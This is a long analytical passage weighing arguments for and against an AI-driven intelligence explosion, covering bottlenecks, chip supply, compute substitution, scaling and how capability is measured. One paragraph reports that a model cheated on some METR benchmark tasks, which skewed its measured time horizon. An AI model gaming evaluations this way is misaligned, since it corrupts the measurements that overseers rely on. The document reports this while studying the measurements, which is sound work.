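Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this kind of feedback between several fields of research, along with a second loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields makes growth infinite within six years. An explosion could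 therefore happen even if r for software alone were slightly below 1, but one that relied on chips would have to wait for factories to make them.

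## Could one slow step or a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Building a chip factory takes years, however quickly AI can design the chips. Bottlenecks like this are Thorstad's third reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. They overlap with his fourth, physical limits, because a shortage usually slows down one step.

### The tenfold ceiling

Thorstad takes his main example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose that one improvement to an AI system takes nine months of design, coding and analysis, plus one month of waiting for a training run. If AI can speed up only the first nine months of work, the improvement will still take at least a month.

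| AI does the nine months of work | The improvement takes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.9 months | 5.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 months | 9.2 times |
| Instantly | 1 month | 10 times |

The arithmetic is right, but the most the whole loop could speed up depends on how much of the total time the slow step takes. Thorstad counts component processes instead, and one process in ten might take half the time, which would limit the speedup to twofold, or a hundredth of it, which would allow up to a hundredfold.

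The weak version could still be true with a tenfold ceiling. To fit five years of progress into one, AI would have to do the nine months of work about nine times faster, but the training run could stay as slow as it is now. The slow step would be a problem for the weak version only if it took up much more of the time. If it took a quarter, progress could be at most four times faster, which is less than the fivefold speedup required.

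The strong version fares worse because it requires the growth rate to keep rising, which the ceiling eventually prevents. But growth can still be very fast after it stops accelerating, as in the earlier example where the pace jumped fivefold and stayed there. If the pace had jumped tenfold instead, intelligence would rise a thousandfold in about 20 months.

That calculation assumes that the old pace would otherwise have continued. If ideas also get harder to find, the tenfold speed-up multiplies a falling pace, so bottlenecks and fishing-out together are a stronger objection than either alone.

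Thorstad's conclusion goes further than his example. In his section on bottlenecks, he says that a single bottleneck would slow growth, but in his summary he says that one would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". A fixed slow step limits how quickly improvements arrive, but not how many arrive in the end. The step may also get faster. If AI systems found a way to finish the month-long training run in three days, the ceiling would rise from ten to a hundred.

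His argument is stronger when he says that a fast and *sustained* process has to overcome every major bottleneck. Each time AI removes the slowest step, another step becomes the slowest. A short burst only has to get past the steps that take up a large share of the time today.

Research itself could be a slow step if researchers can't divide it into enough pieces. Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. An Epoch AI article on the limits of parallel research argues this is implausible because researchers have to find separate useful tasks and then combine the results. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

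### Energy, heat, money and atoms

Thorstad illustrates physical limits by explaining why most experts expect Moore's law to end. Packing more transistors into the same area requires putting more energy through it, and with current technology a circuit overheats if it gets too much. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars, so it is getting harder to reach each target by spending more. The transistors in the best circuits are also only about ten times as wide as an atom. Smaller ones are difficult to make, and quantum effects that engineers could once ignore start to interfere.

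These are good reasons to expect slower progress on a single chip, but an AI company can also buy more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, reports that the computing power behind the most notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, mainly because companies built bigger supercomputers. The largest now contain over 100,000 AI chips. Spreading the work over a large building makes overheating easier to manage, but it uses more energy and costs more. One such machine uses as much power as a medium-sized city, and its hardware costs billions of dollars.

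Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts in total, comparable to what New York state uses. A hundred times that would be roughly all the electricity the world now generates. So if chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient, electricity supply would become a serious obstacle well before AI had a thousand times its present computing power.

Efficiency can probably improve much more. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better chip technology could multiply computing power by about 100 within the current way of building chips, and by about a million before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can physically use. They add that reversible computing, which avoids this minimum by not erasing information, might go further.

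They also estimate how much more efficient algorithms could become, though Thorstad suspects that algorithms may already be close to the best achievable. They suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ calculations, while a human learns with about 10²⁴. This would leave room for a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency just to equal the brain. They guess that a further ten-million-fold gain might be possible, with very wide uncertainty. The 100,000-fold estimate is more persuasive because the brain already achieves that efficiency, but it depends on how much computation training is assumed to need. If the first such AI took only 10²⁷ calculations to train, the gap would be a thousandfold.

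Physical limits exist, as Thorstad says, but they may be very far away. His more modest claim, that growth will slow while people look for ways around each limit, depends on how long each workaround takes.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. The column on what holds each loop back is an interpretation rather than one of their estimates.

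| Loop | Main delay | What holds it back | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Computing power for experiments | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Heat, transistor size, manufacturing | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Energy, materials, money, construction | 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

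The loop in which robots build more robots and factories has the longest delay, but it is also the most likely to accelerate. Once robots can do all of this work, twice as many robots can build twice as many, and growth speeds up if they also improve their own design. In the software loop, doubling research might not double efficiency. Someone who doubts the software loop could therefore still expect an explosion eventually, with years of warning while construction crews and power companies caught up.

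Loops can also support each other. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent if the software and chip technology loops run together and 90 percent if all three do, leaving aside regulation and conflict. They don't expect a combined loop to move at the speed of its slowest part, because AI will first automate the steps with short delays, and the resulting progress can then shorten the longer delays. They also think the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small share of current progress.

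That is a reasonable reply to Thorstad as long as the fast steps can achieve a lot by themselves. A company can adopt a better chip design without waiting for new materials, but it still has to wait for factories to make the chips. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but judging by how fast Nvidia's sales of AI chips have grown, making as many of the new chips as there are AI chips today would take about a year.

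The defenders agree with Thorstad that a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense is very unlikely. Their reasons are that computing power is limited and training takes months. In one scenario they find plausible, software quickly improves a thousandfold, then its improvement slows and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. In that case, the weak version would be true years before anyone could tell whether the strong version was.

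### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

In the software loop, the stock of chips is fixed. The AI researchers run on those chips and also need them to test their ideas, and making the researchers more efficient doesn't shrink the experiments their ideas require.

A laboratory with ten researchers might have enough chips for ten experiments a month. If it adds ninety AI researchers and every idea needs its own experiment, it will have a hundred ideas a month but still test only ten. Economists would call labour and computing power complements in this case. But the extra researchers might be able to spot bad ideas in advance, or test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. Labour would then substitute for computing power, and the same chips would produce more progress.

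Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu build this into the growth model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They replace the amount of labour, L, with a measure of research effort, F, that combines labour with the computing power available for research, K:

F = [w · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here w is the weight given to computing power, and σ (sigma) measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing power stays the same, with the two weighted equally.

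| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | About 500 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | None |

If σ is above 1, computing power never becomes a hard limit, and whether software progress accelerates depends on whether r exceeds 1, as in the last section. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed a higher threshold, which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get *easier* to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

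A σ just below 1 is a much bigger problem for the strong version than for the weak one. At 0.9, research effort has a ceiling, so the strong version would fail in this model unless more chips arrived. But a thousandfold increase in labour would still raise research effort 17-fold, which could easily produce a burst.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies did as prices changed. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. They collected staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

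In their baseline specification, σ is 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing power. In the alternative, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so progress depends on how many of these a company can afford. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

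The estimates differ because chips became cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. If the price of computing falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a fixed amount of computing costs a tenth as much, but an experiment on the scale of the largest model costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. They were switching to something cheaper if they were buying computing power in general. But if they were buying large experiments, they kept paying for something that had become more expensive, presumably because researchers could not do without it.

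The data don't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain almost no information about how companies responded to the price of those experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

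The baseline has problems too. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if computing power as such were what mattered. The fixed ratio of one third could also produce this change, so it is only weak evidence against the baseline. In one robustness check that calculated the price of computing differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89. That is on the other side of the threshold, although the paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar.

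AI might also change the value of σ, or make it matter less. In the specification with large experiments, a laboratory that can learn the same thing from a run a thousandth of the size effectively has a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as constant. If AI researchers kept improving at predicting large results from small tests, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, until the predictions had little room left to improve. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure substitution directly, which would be far more informative than another analysis of the same 27 observations.

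### When humans still do some of the work

In the scenarios so far, AI does all of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI asks what happens if AI can do more and more of the tasks, but some always remain that only humans can do. He separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

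Teaching AI workers to do more jobs isn't enough without also making them more productive, and the reverse is also true. A company with a thousand AI workers might teach them to do every job it has, but it would still have only a thousand workers, spread over more jobs. If it instead made them a million times as productive at the jobs they already had, it would still have to wait for the humans who do the rest.

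The second case is Thorstad's bottleneck, and Tadepalli's model shows when the tenfold figure is correct. Suppose AI labour is unlimited and the human researchers all move to the tasks that AI can't do. The total amount of research then has a ceiling of

(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the humans could do alone, where σ now measures how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another.

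| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Thorstad's example is the 90 percent row with σ at 0. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an existing model of AI and the economy, which makes the ceiling much higher. But these ceilings apply to the amount of research, and progress rises by less than research does when researchers duplicate each other's work. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess, 370 times as much research makes progress only about ten times as fast.

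In the long run, progress accelerates only if the returns for efficiency and for capability, each defined like r in the last section, both exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff. AI's efficiency at a given task has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07.

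Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human takes. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only humans could do. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, well above the threshold.

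If this is right, the limit on how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run is a bigger obstacle than the shrinking share of work that humans still do. The estimate assumes that progress on METR's software tasks carries over to AI research as a whole. Choosing a research direction may be harder to automate than a coding task of the same length, and people may want to keep reviewing the results.

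Tadepalli then drew values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. The capability returns and the efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only the capability returns did in 37 percent, only the efficiency returns in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He says the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

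The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and the available estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's figure combines four of them. The closest to the right measure is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Using that estimate alone would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.4, with a range from 0.5 to 2.2.

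The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate. If experiments are a bottleneck, acceleration is less likely than the 49 percent estimate. The model is too pessimistic in another way, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task. An explosion driven by superhuman judgement therefore can't occur in the model.

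The outcome also depends on how many fields of research a model includes. The last section described a simulation of several fields by Davidson and colleagues, published in 2026 with the US National Bureau of Economic Research, that reaches infinity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

Thorstad's arithmetic shows how research can keep speeding up despite a bottleneck every year, as long as the bottleneck loosens fast enough. If the share of work that AI can't speed up halves every year, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the maximum overall speedup rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. If the share stops shrinking at 2.5 percent, acceleration eventually stops too. The six-year figure is therefore a conditional forecast, and much of the debate is about one of its conditions, fully automated software research.

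### Are chips slowing down?

Thorstad treats slowing hardware progress as evidence that self-improving AI will slow down too. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The supply of AI computing power has grown much faster than Moore's law, which describes a doubling every two years, even while that law was supposed to be ending.

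Growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI says signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These figures refute Thorstad only if better chips are responsible for the growth, and much of it comes from spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year, which would leave a factor of 1.7 for spending, or a little over half of the growth measured in doublings. Epoch AI's sales table suggests that spending had an even larger share in an earlier period. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, the computing power of the Nvidia chips sold rose about elevenfold and their estimated cost rose more than eightfold, so spending accounts for about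 3.1 of the 3.5 doublings. This comparison probably understates how much chips normally improve, because the period covers only one change of chip generation and the later total includes weaker chips designed for sale in China.

More recent sales reflect both causes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips by their supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful on average, and the rest of the increase came from the larger number of chips. Newer chips can also be better suited to running AI agents than their raw speed suggests. In one year, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in agent capacity is arguably more relevant to a loop that depends on the number of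 AI researchers.

Chip-making does have bottlenecks, sometimes in unexpected places. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors together) limited production in 2025, rather than the supply of the processors themselves.

AI companies may run short of money before they reach physical limits. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of growth at that rate would raise Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion. Thorstad warned that capital for chip factories is running out, and his warning applies at least as well to the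 companies that buy the chips.

If chip sales slowed, a burst of software progress could still take place on the chips already installed. The strong version needs far more growth. If the computing power sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half years. Even if chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year, annual spending on them would have to rise almost fiftyfold in that time. Companies could afford this only if AI had already made the economy much larger, so without help from software, the chip loops are unlikely to produce a thousandfold rise quickly.

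## Does more computing power make AI proportionally more intelligent?

Thorstad's fifth reason for doubt is that intelligence grows sublinearly in computing power, meaning that it rises by a smaller factor than computing power does. Even if better chips and software supplied a thousand times as much computing power, Thorstad argues, AI would not become a thousand times as intelligent.

Thorstad's main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared performance with computing power in five fields. In each, computing power grew exponentially, but performance rose by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase.

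| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points (the standard rating scale) |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of how well the prediction matches the real molecule |
| Weather | Three-day forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful drilling |

Chess illustrates why more computing power may not make AI proportionally more intelligent. If a program considers ten possible moves at each turn, it has 10,000 positions to evaluate four turns ahead and a million to evaluate six turns ahead. Each extra turn of foresight takes ten times as much computation as the last.

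Thorstad also points to computer hardware, where the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad says that anyone who believes this has to explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why so much more of it would make a machine proportionately better at designing AI. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by transistor count, but it doesn't show how far short of proportional the true relationship falls.

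### How far short of proportional?

Thorstad wrongly concludes that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires faster than exponential growth in computing power. The table uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| How intelligence depends on computing power | Computing power needed for a thousandfold rise in intelligence | Time needed |
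|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1,000 times | 3 years |
| As its square root | 1 million times | 6 years |
| One more point for each tenfold increase, starting from 10 points | 10^9,990 times | 9,990 years |

The square root and the points system are both sublinear, but with the square root, exponential growth in computing power still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at half the rate. Thorstad's conclusion holds for the points system, where intelligence depends on the logarithm of computing power. So his argument works only if the relationship is logarithmic or close to it.

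He also discusses scaling laws, formulas for how an AI model's errors decrease as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Thorstad notes that these formulas fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs, that most researchers who study them doubt current growth will continue, and that a shortage of any one input can limit a model's performance. But the formulas are power laws, like the square root, not logarithms. They also predict only a model's errors on a test, and no formula converts those errors into a measure of intelligence. A language model that gets 10 percent better at predicting the next word might improve greatly at research or hardly at all.

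Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Thorstad accepts this but says nobody has turned it into an argument that sharp jumps will lead all the way to superintelligence.

### Ratings, odds and percentages

For chess and Go, the logarithmic pattern in the table of five fields comes from how people measure playing strength. An Elo rating is itself a logarithm, as Ord points out. On the underlying scale, the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win.

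A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a chess program's strength by about four. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. This linear growth in rating means that strength grew exponentially, by about 24 percent a year, doubling roughly every three years. Strength still grows less than proportionally with computing power, since ten times the computing power brings only four times the strength, but the relationship is a power law, which allows exponential growth.

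Neither ratings nor odds of winning are obviously the right scale for measuring intelligence at chess. In 2021, the best chess program had a rating of 3,547, and the highest rating any human had achieved was 2,882. The program's rating was 23 percent higher, but its odds of beating that human were about 46 to one. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how many times more intelligent the program was.

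Drilling success can't grow exponentially for long because it is measured as a percentage. A success rate that starts at 10 percent and doubles every year reaches 80 percent after three years and can't double again. The protein score also stops at 100, and the error in a weather forecast can't fall below zero. So no percentage score could show the consistent exponential growth that Thorstad asks for, however intelligent machines became.

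Counting failures instead of successes removes the ceiling. A system that improves from 90 to 99 and then to 99.9 percent accuracy goes from one failure in ten tasks to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand. The average time between failures grows exponentially, but this measure can overstate progress. Ord notes that it becomes infinite at 100 percent accuracy, even though reaching that level is an impressive but finite achievement.

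The AI researcher Marcus Hutter gives a similar example in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Suppose we measure a chess program's intelligence, I, on a scale where perfect play is 1, and programs improve steadily until they reach 1 on a certain date. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), it becomes infinite on that date, although the programs play exactly the same games. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible.

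Thorstad's claim that performance grows linearly "at best" therefore depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Claims about a true mathematical singularity depend less on the scale. Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm, so switching between them cannot create or remove a singularity. This helps neither side much, because the strong version doesn't require intelligence to become infinite.

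The strong version needs a scale on which intelligence can rise by orders of magnitude, but a defender can't simply choose the one that gives the largest numbers. Chess programs became several hundred thousand times stronger by the odds measure between 1957 and 2019, but gained no abilities outside chess. Thorstad is right to ask what a thousandfold gain would let a machine do.

### Measuring the length of tasks

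Task length has no upper limit, and people can understand it without a theory of intelligence. METR uses it to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. To measure task length, METR times skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

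In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 197 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that it had reached about a working week by late November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures followed METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

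If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year, the same as Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective compute. Even if it doubles only every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold a year. If these estimates are roughly right, task length has recently grown almost in proportion to effective compute. Task length is the kind of measure that Thorstad said nobody had supplied. METR introduced it in March 2025, about a year after he published his paper.

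The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) reported that the choice of tasks alone often made the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent.

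Cheating causes larger measurement errors. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Only five of METR's 228 tasks at the time took humans 16 hours or longer. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long a human would need for many of them.

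Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether a machine that can do a ten-hour task is ten times as intelligent as one that can do a one-hour task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how 26 AI systems performed on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each tenfold increase adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. There, a rating based on difficulty would rise in a nearly straight line while task length grew exponentially, just as a player's Elo rating rises in a straight line while the odds of winning grow exponentially.

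The tasks also cover only part of intelligence. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two models and four others all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work.

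If AI's performance on messy work always lagged by the same amount, it would improve at the same rate and just reach each level later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. Naam compared the lengths of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, as extrapolated from METR's trend, with the lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from inside their companies at the same threshold. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap keeps widening, METR's trend overstates how quickly AI is improving at actual research.

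Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system could do this kind of task at any length with perfect reliability. It might still need far more data than a person to learn something new.

### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Thorstad suggests this as one way to measure intelligence, perhaps with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles Chollet designed for the purpose.

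AI has since improved quickly on later versions of ARC. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve every environment in the test and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

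These results show that in eight months the leading models largely acquired an ability they had almost entirely lacked, but they don't measure how fast intelligence grew. The score can't exceed 100 percent, so a model that goes from 1 to 70 percent multiplies its score by 70, while one that starts at 70 percent can't raise its score by half. The table shows a hypothetical model whose odds of solving a puzzle double every month.

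| Month | Odds of success, compared with the start | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 16 times | 14% |
| 8 | 256 times | 72% |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 97.6% |
| 16 | 65,536 times | 99.8% |

The odds grow at a constant exponential rate, but someone who saw only the scores would think that progress accelerated sharply between the fourth and eighth months and had almost stopped by the twelfth. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore compatible with steady progress, and a plateau near 100 percent would not show that progress had slowed.

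Combining the versions of the test doesn't solve this problem, because each has different puzzles and its own ceiling. The scores also leave out part of what Chollet wants to measure. He defines intelligence in terms of skill relative to the resources used to acquire it, so a model that improves because its developers gave it far more computing power or practice has not necessarily become more intelligent in his sense. Astra's score also rose from 70.3 to 100 percent with a different setup, so the test partly measures things outside the model.

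### More researchers or more intelligent ones?

Most recent growth models avoid all these difficulties by measuring efficiency. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers, each as intelligent as before. This step doesn't require converting computing power into intelligence, so Thorstad's fifth reason doesn't apply to it.

With this solution, the models describe what Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than the intelligence explosion that Good and Chalmers predicted. If efficiency rises a millionfold, they predict a million times as many AI workers, but not that any of them will understand something the first one could not. Ord thinks the models may give a lower limit on what could happen, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent and would presumably do so where that helped more. But he says the lack of a model of an intelligence explosion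 remains an important gap.

Hutter distinguishes intelligence from speed, noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. If we speed up a mind and everything around it equally, the mind makes the same decisions and notices no change. If we speed up only the mind, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can work out from the same information. For example, in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a computer that already played perfectly could become a million times faster without playing any better.

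Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions, although he allows that a larger society can produce more inventions in the same time. He finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even with better algorithms, because limited computing power limits each individual's intelligence. Forethought considers such an explosion decently likely. Hutter is right that there must be a limit, but he doesn't show that it is close to the human level, and he doubts that humans are near the top of the scale.

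Hutter also admits that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Many algorithms give better answers when they have more time, and a company that makes its AI more efficient can use the savings to train a larger model instead of running more copies. Thorstad's fifth reason then applies again, because the company has to turn computing power into intelligence. The strong version depends on this conversion because it predicts machines far more intelligent than any human, but the weak version can do without it if many more workers at the level of the best human researchers are enough for a burst of progress.

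The feedback loop depends on how much more research a more capable system produces. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into steps: a higher capability score leads to more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort raises the score again. The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Small gains on such a score could have large effects. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power adds one point, as in the logarithmic row of the earlier table, but that each point makes a machine three times as productive at research. Each tenfold increase then triples a machine's productivity, so productivity grows much faster than the logarithm of computing power. Davidson tentatively concludes that a moderate rise in the index has recently brought a large rise in the amount of research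 AI can do, after adjusting for quality.

That relationship could still depend on which ability improves. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If AI research depends more on writing software than on mathematics, the model with the lower overall score might contribute more to it.

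## Could AI capability grow faster than exponentially?

If a small gain in capability brings a large gain in research, AI might improve by a higher percentage every year. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets out the conditions for this with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities change as the system improves.

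### Infinite in eighteen months

In Bostrom's best-known example, outside researchers supply a constant amount of effort, and the AI system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, I. Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. The outside researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. If I is 1 when the system contributes as much as everyone else, and t is the time in months, the example becomes:

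dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · I · (1 + I)

Inside the brackets, the 1 is the outside researchers' effort and the I is the system's. The I before the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance. The solution is:

I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and reaches 8 times its starting level after 15. It passes 1,000 times its starting level after 17.97 months, which Thorstad gives as 17.9. At 18 months the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. Without the system's own contribution, intelligence would only have doubled in those 18 months.

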